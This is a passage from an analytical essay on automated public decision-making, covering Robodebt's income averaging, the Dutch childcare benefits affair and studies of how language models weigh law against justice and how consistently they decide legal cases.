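| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

She received A$6,500, the amount she was legally entitled to. The averaged calculation assigns half of her wages to months when she earned nothing, so it allows her only A$650 and treats the other A$5,850 as a debt.

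Much the same thing happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed the benefit data for the official inquiry, described her case in The Conversation. He found that hardly anyone had the steady income that averaging assumes. Among people who had earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings, and more than 80% had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight away from their average.

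Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only "relatively seldom" and usually by agreement, according to the inquiry's finding quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. The scheme made it routine and cut back the human investigation that might have caught the errors. It also reversed the burden of proof. Considine and colleagues explain that people received few details of how the agency had calculated the debt. To challenge it, they had to wait a long time to reach the department and find documents showing that their original reports were right.

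The software divided by 26 correctly, so a malfunction was not to blame. People chose the formula, and The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the inquiry that officials ignored advice and serious questions about whether it was legal.

According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily reports that the agency wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026, a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

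Averaging was excellent if measured only by noise, because two people with the same tax record, reports and dates on benefits would get the same debt. If hundreds of officers had done this work by hand, some would have made mistakes, but others would have noticed that Amato was a student and asked when she stopped working. Their disagreement would have given people like her an argument on appeal, and might have warned a manager that something was wrong. Perfect consistency removes that warning and can repeat one injustice thousands of times.

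The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that income averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Its report, delivered in July 2023, contains 57 recommendations. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission asked for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, and notices about automation on departments' websites. Bovens and Zouridis had called for similar openness 21 years earlier. IDM also quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the report's basic message to be that there should have been "a human in the loop". However, a human who saw only the averaged income would probably have approved the debt.

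### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

People took most of the decisions that ruined families in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although it is often presented as another case of harsh automated decisions. The affair concerns an allowance that helps working parents with the cost of childcare, which is separate from the largely automated child benefit described above. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance, and parents pay the rest of the bill themselves.

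For years, the authority treated parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share as if they had no right to any allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and a mother is entitled to 90% of it. She receives €9,000 in advance and should pay €1,000 herself, but can prove only €900. If the authority bases her allowance on the €9,900 she can prove she paid, she is entitled to €8,910 and owes €90. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owes the full €9,000 because she could not prove she paid the last €100. Some parents claimed for several children over several years and ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

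Part of this came from the 2005 act on income-related benefits, which required parents to repay in full any amount the authority had to recover and had no general hardship clause. The authority paid benefits before checking claims, so parents had usually spent the money by the time it asked for evidence.

The rule that a small shortfall reduces the allowance to zero came from the Dutch tax authority's reading of the law, not from its wording. The authority defended this reading in court, and the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most administrative cases, accepted it until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. It also ruled that the authority had to weigh the consequences before demanding everything back. The relevant wording of the law had not changed, so officials had probably had room for a fairer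 result all along.

Officials made matters worse in ways no statute required. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they stopped payments to whole groups of its customers. They labelled many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in one of these group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

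Software mattered mainly in choosing whom to check. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to score the risk in applications, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A harsh rule turned a missing receipt into a debt of €9,000, and the model helped determine which parents had to produce the receipt. Two families with identical gaps in their records could therefore be treated very differently, because officials might apply the rule to one and never check the other. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to everyone, whereas the Dutch tax authority combined a rigid rule with unequal checks.

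Parliament added a hardship clause to the act in 2020, after the Council of State's ruling and criticism from an official advisory committee. The clause allows the government to depart from the rules when they would cause serious unfairness. An earlier clause might have helped some parents, but it would have depended on the same officials who had chosen the harshest available reading and resisted advice to change it. A parliamentary committee criticised the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month.

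The damage has been harder to repair where officials made the decisions than where a formula did. In Australia a single formula had produced the unlawful debts, so the government could identify them from the method of calculation and refund the money, although compensation took years longer. The Dutch authority had to reopen individual files to find out what officials had done to each family and why. This was so slow that in December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, without waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

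## Do language models apply the rule or weigh the circumstances?

An LLM can consider a hospital discharge letter that a program enforcing a fixed deadline would ignore. Researchers have tested how models treat such facts by giving them invented cases that people had also decided and real cases that courts had already closed.

### A war crimes appeal

The best-known experiment was first run on people. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 American federal judges decide a simulated appeal, based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and published the results in 2016. The file had four versions, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point) or conflicted with it.

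*Formalism* means deciding only by the legal rule or precedent, without regard to sympathy or the justice of the result. A formalist judge would uphold a lower court's decision if it followed precedent and overturn it if it didn't, whoever the defendant was. A judge guided only by sympathy would decide based on the defendant, whether or not the lower court had followed precedent.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran the same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the original experiment had shown much the same pattern, while the professional judges had responded to how the defendant was portrayed and much less to precedent.

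Posner and Saran then tried to use prompts to make GPT-4o less formalistic. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. These results come from their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had Anthropic's model Claude write and then lightly edited. The summary concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't show that. Another prompt might have worked, and so might different training of the same architecture.

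According to a Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either how fallible human judges are or how wise. Posner and Saran lean towards the second view. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes with some amusement their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professional judges because it decided like a student.

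That argument overlooks the possibility that students are better at following precedent, even though experienced judges are better at many other things, such as running a trial. A likeable defendant may deserve a lighter sentence, but it is hard to see why being likeable should help him win an argument about what the law is. Few judges would write in a judgment that they had ruled for a defendant because he seemed decent, which suggests that such a ruling is favouritism more than mercy.

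The sample of judges is also small. If the judges were divided evenly, about 15 read one portrayal of the defendant and about 16 read the other, so one judge deciding differently would change a group's result by six or seven percentage points. The experiment is good evidence about GPT-4o's decisions in this one case, but weaker evidence that precedent hardly matters to federal judges.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

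About a year later, Posner and Saran published a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, which used a less exotic case. A driver gives a friend a lift, and the friend is hurt in an accident in Kansas or Nebraska. The lawsuit is in Wyoming or South Dakota, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies (a choice-of-law question).

Wyoming has a rule for deciding which state's law applies: the judge uses the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge uses the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were. Klerman and Spamann had already run it on 61 federal judges.

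According to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, while the judges did so in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some other models in the study did not. The judges' figure is startling because there were only two states to choose from, so choosing at random would have been right half the time.

In the judges' defense, a departure under a standard need not be an error. Suppose the driver and passenger both live in Nebraska, set out from there and crash ten miles inside Kansas. Wyoming's rule requires Kansas law. Under South Dakota's standard, one judge may think the place of the accident matters most, while another gives more weight to the ties that both people, their friendship and their journey have to Nebraska. If the researchers have marked Kansas as correct, they will count the second judge as wrong,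 even though she applied the standard properly. Posner and Saran adopt Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law, but they warn that some departures may be legitimate uses of the discretion that a standard gives.

This reply can't excuse most of the judges. If every departure had been a legitimate use of the standard, the judges in Wyoming, who had the rule, would have been right every time. For the average to be 52% with equal groups, the judges in South Dakota, who had the standard, would have been right only 4% of the time. Judges did follow the law more often under the rule, but the difference was far smaller than that and not statistically significant, so many of them must have departed from a plain rule.

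The judges may have been careless, since federal judges usually have clerks to research such points. The University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's April 2026 lecture describes them as inconsistent and sometimes mistaken about the facts or the law. This account is less flattering than one in which judges bend the law because they see that applying it would be unjust.

GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard is harder to interpret than its score under the Wyoming rule. If the standard leaves room for judgment, a model that always gives the expected answer may have weighed the same factors the same way each time or treated the standard as if it were a rule, and its accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

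### Follow the law, or do justice

In both experiments the sympathetic facts had little to do with the legal question, so ignoring them was at least defensible. An official who receives a late claim with a hospital letter has a harder choice, because the letter is relevant to the deadline's purpose.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which the legal rule conflicts with justice. In six experiments with short invented cases, covering about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

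People balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by what was just, the models disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons or being able to read precedents also changed people's decisions, but neither made much difference to the models.

If this pattern held for the late claims, a model told to "apply the statute" would refuse everyone who filed on day 33, including the woman who was in hospital. Told to "decide what is just", it would pay her, and probably also the claimant who could easily have filed on time but will lose her flat. A sensible official would treat the deadline as a reason to refuse and ask how strong that reason is in each case. She would pay the woman who was in hospital and perhaps hesitate over the other claimant.

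The person who writes the instruction would then hold most of the discretion, much as the programmer did when he decided how to round up the hours. Coan and Surden (2025) reach a similar view about constitutional questions, where they found models' answers highly sensitive to the prompt's wording and to counterarguments. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* even calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgment.

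"Follow the law" is an ambiguous instruction because judges disagree about whether a rule's purpose is part of the law. A model that responds to it by applying the rule literally is following one side's view, possibly without anyone at the agency having intended that.

Katz and Zamir had slightly more success with prompts than Posner and Saran did. Telling the models to consider their sympathy for the parties, or asking them to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though they stayed far more rigid than people. Both teams tested GPT-4o with these two kinds of prompt. The results most likely differ because Katz and Zamir ran six experiments with tens of thousands of decisions, enough to detect a modest shift that Posner and Saran would miss with one war crimes appeal.

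The models' answers also varied much less than people's, partly because the researchers compared repeated answers from one model with answers from many different people. Repeated answers from one model resemble one judge deciding the same case again, so they leave out the differences between judges that make up much of the noise in human decisions. Whether models treat like cases alike across runs, wordings and versions is a separate question. Katz and Zamir regard consistency as generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings.

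Private contracts show a similar difference. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which one party to a contract runs into real hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights and even took on part of the other side's loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as correct both legally and morally. The moral judgment is the more surprising result, because GPT-4o could have treated enforcement as legally allowed but holding back as kinder, which is how a merciful decision works.

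### Real crimes, and three possible judgments

Criminal sentencing differs from all of these cases because the law itself usually requires the judge to weigh the circumstances, so a judge who hands down the ordinary sentence without considering them has not followed the law.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, built a test from 256 concluded criminal cases in 18 countries. A model receives audio, images and text from the case, along with candidate statutes and comparable precedents. It has to work out the charge, the kind of outcome (which they call the disposition) and the sentence, and give its reasons. For every case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote out three judgments:

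- the judgment that the court recorded,
- a rigid one, which applies the matching statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances,
- an ungrounded one, which argues from the story of the case on legal grounds that nothing supports.

The researchers then check which of the three the model's outcome is closest to. The distance between two outcomes is

ρ = λ_d × [1 if the dispositions differ, otherwise 0] + λ_s × |log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)| / log(1 + s_max)

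Here s and s′ are the two sentences, s_max is the longest sentence in the data, and the λs set how much each part counts. The logarithms make the formula compare sentences by ratio, so the gap between one year and two counts for much more than the gap between 19 years and 20.

The share of cases in which a model's sentence is closest to the court's is a generous measure of agreement. Suppose the court gave 24 months in prison, the rigid judgment is 60 months and the ungrounded one is 6. Any prison sentence from 13 to 38 months counts as closest to the court's, so a model that gives 38 months is counted as agreeing with the court even though its sentence is 14 months longer.

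For the cases where a model lands elsewhere, Tu and colleagues calculate a *polarity* score:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

A model that always misses on the rigid side scores +1, and one that always misses on the ungrounded side scores −1. The results for the 128 test cases, converted from percentages to numbers of cases, were:

| Model | Nearest to the court | Nearest to rigid | Nearest to ungrounded | Polarity |
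|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

GPT-5.6's answer was closest to the court's decision in 93.75% of cases. Its polarity looks strongly rigid but is based on only eight misses. If each miss were equally likely to be rigid or ungrounded, a split of seven to one or more uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The four commercial models together made 39 rigid misses and 14 ungrounded ones, which is stronger evidence of rigidity, although they may have missed some of the same cases.

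Tu and colleagues conclude that failure changes direction with scale, with open-weight models (those that anyone can download) drifting to unsupported grounds and commercial models to the statute's default. The table suggests a simpler description. Every open-weight model had at least as many rigid misses as every commercial model. The open-weight models also had many more ungrounded misses, which makes their polarity negative. Rigid misses make up most of the commercial models' errors because these models make few ungrounded ones, not because they are more rigid in absolute terms.

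Size is also a doubtful explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 304 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about ten times as many as the other two open-weight models, but its misses tend to be in the same direction as theirs.

The scoring also doesn't fully support the labels, because the researchers compare only outcomes. A model that misheard a recording and convicted the defendant of a more serious offence might give the same sentence as one that applied the rule rigidly. The 14 systems they tested ranked almost identically on closeness to the court and on how often they identified the right charge, with a correlation of 0.98. Much of the systems' apparent skill at weighing circumstances may therefore just be skill at identifying the crime.

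### Building a system that weighs

Tu and colleagues also built a system called JusticeAgent, which runs an existing model in several roles without retraining it. One agent works on each element of the offence, such as whether there was an injury and how serious it was, and may assert only what the evidence supports. When every element is either established or marked as unestablished, a judge agent decides the case. Its reasoning must be a syllogism, with the statute as the first premise and the established facts as the second.

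The judge agent also receives "contextual skills", which are notes on how courts have treated comparable circumstances. The system draws these from its own work on a separate set of cases, and a checker assesses each one's reliability without seeing how the final judgment scored. A skill stays in the library only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range is above a threshold. Two failures only put a skill on hold because they could be bad luck, while 17 failures in 20 uses lead to a rewrite.

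With Qwen3.8-27B, JusticeAgent's output was closest to the court's decision in 109 of 128 cases, up from 70 without it. Both kinds of miss became less common, with ungrounded ones falling from 39 to 7 and rigid ones from 19 to 12. JusticeAgent also did better than six existing methods on the same model, but with so few cases, its margins over them could be due to chance.

The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. Without the element-by-element fact-finding, ungrounded misses rose from 7 to 17, as one would expect if careful fact-finding keeps a judgment grounded. Removing the contextual skills raised rigid misses from 12 to 14 and ungrounded ones from 7 to 9. The balance hardly changed, so these figures don't support the researchers' claim that the removal pushed the misses towards the statutory default.

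Replacing the audio with a written description lowered average accuracy by 24 points, more than twice the drop from any other change. A model can weigh a person's circumstances only if its input includes them, and a summary leaves out much of that information. Australia's plan to drop employment advisers had the same weakness.

### When victims and employers change the answer

A strictly formalist model would not judge a victim differently because of her bad luck. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested this with five models, running each prompt ten times. In the story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on a nine-point scale.

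Lucia behaves the same way in both stories, but every model rated her higher when she was the victim. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an earlier study of people, the same kind of change raised the rating by about 0.5 points.

A second story, about a sexual assault, gave less clear results. Two of the models gave the woman the top score of 9 even in the version where nothing happened to her, so their ratings had no room to rise. Other models often refused to answer. The claim that models favour victims more than people do therefore depends mainly on the story about the broken iPad.

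Rating Lucia's character is also different from deciding the claim. Nobody asked the models whether the classmate should pay for the iPad, and a model could rate Lucia more highly and still decide strictly by the law.

Two other tests in the study did ask for decisions. In a discrimination case against an employer, the models awarded roughly one and a half to three times as much when the company was prestigious. That could be bias, or the models may have assumed that prestigious firms pay higher salaries, so the employees had lost more. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor who stole from patients to about a year more than a receptionist who did the same. For the three other models that answered, the gap was about three months at most, and sometimes the receptionist got the longer sentence.

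This study is small, with one story per test, and some of its figures differ between the text and the tables. Its results need not conflict with Posner and Saran's. In the war crimes appeal and the car accident, a rule or precedent pointed to an answer, but no rule sets how many points Lucia's character deserves or how many million dollars an employee should get. Where the law leaves a number open, facts that a formalist would ignore may have more influence. Benefit officers make similarly open decisions every day when they judge whether there is "good cause".

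### Why would a model be a formalist?

Posner's explanation, as the University of Chicago Law School reports it, is that models learn from judges' published opinions. These present the "official story" of the law, in which the result follows from the rules. A judge who was moved by pity will seldom say so in her opinion, so a model learns how judges justify decisions rather than what led to them. Law students learn from much the same opinions, which would explain why GPT-4o resembled the students.

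The official story may explain what a model does when asked to act as a judge, but it can't be the whole explanation. Models also learn from novels, newspapers and arguments about whether somebody deserved a second chance, which can support a different answer. When Katz and Zamir asked for justice, the models readily set the law aside.

The evidence that instructions and set-up matter is stronger. It includes the switch that Katz and Zamir found, and JusticeAxis adds a comparison of the same Qwen model under several methods. When the model worked alone, its misses leaned towards the ungrounded judgment, with a polarity of −0.34. With a prompt that asked for a syllogism, the polarity was +0.12. With a method that let it search the legal materials in steps, the polarity was +0.84, and 23 of its 25 misses were rigid. The model's weights never changed, so the direction in which it errs can't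 be a fixed trait.

Developers also train commercial models to do what the user asks, which may be why the models disregard everything else when told to follow the law. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

A model's age makes some difference. Posner and Saran see models moving towards error-free formalism, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never departed from the law while some other models did. But GPT-4o, an older model, already ignored sympathy in 2025, so the newer models' gain seems to be in accuracy. In sentencing, accuracy includes weighing the circumstances, because the law requires it, and GPT-5.6 came closest to the courts there. One disposition may explain both results: a capable model does what the law in front of it appears to require, whether that is applying a rule or considering the offender. If so, an agency that wants hospital stays to count should write that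 into its instructions and not rely on the model's sympathy. Katz and Zamir's results are a reason to test such instructions before relying on them, since the models they tested handled one demand at a time and failed to balance two.

### Is the court's decision the right target?

Tu and colleagues treat the court's recorded decision as the correct answer in their benchmark. This is reasonable for the charge but more doubtful for the sentence, because another judge might have chosen a different one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models as legal decision tools, points out that many legal questions have no objective standard that settles them, and that either answer may be defensible.

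In the Polish exam for early-career judges, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, the most popular punishment. If one candidate's decision, picked at random, became the official record, a model that always chose a suspended sentence would match it 54% of the time. No model could do better without knowing which candidate had written the decision.

GPT-5.6 got the disposition right in 97% of the JusticeAxis cases and the exact sentence in 85%. Either these cases left the courts much less discretion than the Polish one did, or the model had clues to the outcomes. The lawyers who prepared the files knew how the cases had ended, and their choice of background facts and precedents may have hinted at the results. The cases were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers gave the participants false names and allowed no internet searches, which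 makes recall less likely but doesn't exclude it.

Even when a model truly matches human decisions, those decisions may be unfair. A model scored on how well it matched the Florida officers' tickets would do well by giving minority drivers fewer discounts. JusticeAgent's contextual skills carry a similar risk because they record what courts have tended to do in comparable circumstances, and the checker tests whether a skill is reliable, not whether the courts were fair.

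Reading the model's reasons would help only up to a point. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects that supporters of LLMs in legal interpretation treat a persuasive text as proof of principled reasoning, when their own experiments show that a machine can produce the text without the reasoning. Posner also doubts whether the reasons a model gives produced its decision. His account of the official story implies that judges' opinions are open to the same doubt.

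Katz proposes judging such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Sensitivity is the closest of these to good discretion, and researchers can test it without knowing the right outcome in every case. If a statute says the agency may accept a late claim for good reason, they could prepare four versions of the woman's file, with or without the hospital letter and with or without a charming cover note. A good decision-maker's answers should depend on the letter but not on the note. A fifth version could replace the hospital with a serious illness at home, to test whether the model responds to the reason for the exception or only to the word "hospital".

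Spamann and Klöhn used this design in 2016, except that their sympathetic facts had little bearing on the legal question, so a judge could be right to ignore them. The hospital letter does bear on the legal question here, so a model that ignored it would be misusing its discretion under the statute.

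## Do language models decide like cases alike?

A model might correctly respond to the hospital letter and ignore the charming cover note, yet decide the same file differently the next day. Katz and Zamir found little variation in the answers of three models from 2025, but they compared repeated answers to the same short cases. In an agency, offices might also word their prompts differently, claimants might describe the same problem well or badly, and managers would eventually replace the model.

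Researchers call all of this "inconsistency", so their percentages often measure different things. It helps to separate four sources of variation and compare them with the kinds of noise in human decisions:

| What changes | What stays the same | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Model, prompt and file | Occasion noise |
| The wording of the prompt, or the rules around the relevant one | Model and facts | Level or pattern noise between offices that use different prompts |
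| An irrelevant fact, or the skill of an advocate | Model, prompt and everything that should count | A judge's personal quirk, which is pattern noise if colleagues don't share it |
| The model | Prompt and file | Level and pattern noise between judges |

A model may react to an irrelevant fact the same way every time. A judge who is always harsher to tall defendants has no occasion noise in that respect, but he gives different sentences to two defendants who differ only in height. If every judge did the same, comparing the judges would not reveal it.

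### The same file twice

When an operator sets an LLM's temperature to 0, the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't.

One cause is rounding. A computer calculates the probabilities by adding many numbers and keeps a limited number of digits at each step, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the resulting 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

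Commercial services process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers. This usually makes no difference to the answer. But if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the sums can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. A claimant's result could then depend on how busy the service was when the clerk submitted the case. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can make results repeatable by using software that always adds in the same order, although some cases would still be near ties.

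In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in cases based on real American appeals. All three models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at temperature 0.

Suppose a model grants a particular claim in 70% of runs, and two people file identical claims. The model grants both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and refuses both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases, one person gets the money and the other doesn't.

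The agency could run each file five times and follow the majority. At least three of the five runs will grant the claim 84% of the time, so the two claimants will get different answers with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%. How much this helps depends on how close the case is:

| Chance that one run grants the claim | Different answers with one run each | Different answers with the majority of five |
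|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% |

Voting nearly removes the variation in fairly clear cases but doesn't reduce it when the model is equally likely to give either answer. It also makes the model's more common answer even more common, whether or not that answer is right. If the claim in the example should have been refused, voting raises the chance of a wrong decision from 70% to 84%.

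Current models are steadier than this on many questions, even some hard ones. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, took five American appeals from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection and added five from England and Wales and five from Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. When the models saw the facts and the legal question but no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case 95–97% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 89–93% of the time, and Magistral Small, a small open-weight model, did so 71% of the time.

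With Sonnet 4.5 at its steadiest, two identical files would therefore get different winners about 3–6% of the time, and with Magistral Small about 29–41%. (The lower figures apply if all the wavering is in a few cases that the model decides like a coin toss, and the higher ones if it is spread evenly.)

Ranking people by need is also hard because a model has to apply the same idea of need to hundreds of files. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questionnaires from homeless households in St. Louis, where some of the same researchers also studied caseworkers' overrides. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used two small models from 2024 that they could run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared two households at a time and chose which should have priority for transitional housing. The researchers turned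 thousands of these choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole procedure.

A model counted as inconsistent if its two rankings differed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Llama's pairs of rankings scored between 0.13 and 0.25. DeepSeek's scored 0.48 for single adults, 0.28 for families and 0.03 for young people, so a young person near the top of one DeepSeek list could be almost anywhere on the other.

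The rankings also barely correlated with the two points systems that the city uses to measure vulnerability (correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22). Since the rankings might have reflected something the points systems missed, Pokharel and colleagues checked whether they predicted who actually received intensive housing support. For single adults, the better points system ranked a person who got support above one who didn't 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51–52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every method scored between 51% and 57%, barely better than chance. The models did no better than the points systems, which were poor predictors themselves, partly because support depends on what housing is free.

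These results are weak evidence about larger models. In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ten pairs of household profiles and asked about each pair ten times. The models mostly repeated their choice for a given pair. But when given only the household data, a model might favour the household more likely to become homeless again in one pair and the less likely one in another. Laypeople had done much the same in an earlier study. This may not be a fault, since the households also differed in income, disability and number of children, but it makes the model's policy hard to identify.

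### Changing the wording

A language model computes the probabilities of its answer from every word of the prompt, so rewording the prompt can change them. The change may be systematic, with the model always granting a claim under one wording and always refusing it under another. In that case, running the file five times with the same wording won't remove the difference.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive test of this, gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes about the ordinary meaning of a policy. In one, based on a real lawsuit, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and the daughter is later hurt on it. The researchers asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Another asked whether the model disagreed with the statement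 that the contractor was *not* covered.

A model counted as fully consistent on a case only if its answers to all nine wordings meant the same thing. This happened in 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and case, compared with about eight expected if the models had been guessing.

Not all the models were guessing. GPT-4, the strongest in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 cases. The strict count understates its consistency because one confusing question is enough to fail the test. Four of the wordings, three of them with "disagree" or "not covered" in the question, produced two-thirds of the minority answers. People also have trouble with double negatives, but the study did not give the nine wordings to a human comparison group. More worryingly, the answers still agreed in only a third of the combinations when the researchers left out those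 four wordings.

Most of these models were small, and many had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so the results are a poor guide to what a commercial model of 2026 would do. They are still a good reason to test any model on several wordings before using it.

The study also shows why consistency alone is a bad target. With the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer in all 138 cases. Both versions of Llama 3.2 1B said that every loss was covered, while the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions said that none was. Such models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to a stopped clock, treat like cases alike only because they give every case the same answer.

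An agency also has to choose how much of the law to put in the prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this choice can affect how strict a model is. They had six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge whether an AI assistant had broken a rule in each of 500 conversations. The rules were 57 simplified instructions from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. The prompt contained either one rule or all 57.

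In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set of rules. Depending on the model, the rate at which it found violations changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, nearly always falling when the model saw the full set.

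Liao and colleagues call this greater leniency, but the models could equally be too strict when they see a rule alone. Some of the largest changes involved rules of style, such as being concise or warm, which a sensible reader would balance against other instructions. Lawyers likewise read a section of a statute in light of the rest. The study has no answer key, so it can't show which verdict was better.

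The models' verdicts on the full set of rules contradicted their rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. Some of that increase may occur because checking more rules separately creates more chances for error. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it sees a rule alone, checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷).

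Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict reduced the contradictions for three models and increased them for two, including Haiku 5.5. Retraining worked better, lowering Gemma 4 31B's contradiction rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state which take priority also worked better, which suggests that unclear drafting caused part of the problem.

Nobody has repeated this experiment with a benefits statute. If the pattern held there, an office that pasted only the 30-day deadline into its prompt might refuse more late claims than one that pasted in the whole act, even though both used the same model. This difference would be level noise, and neither office would have reason to notice it.

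### Irrelevant facts and good advocates

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested how language models respond to facts that should make no difference to a criminal sentence. They produced 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes where a detail could matter in law, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

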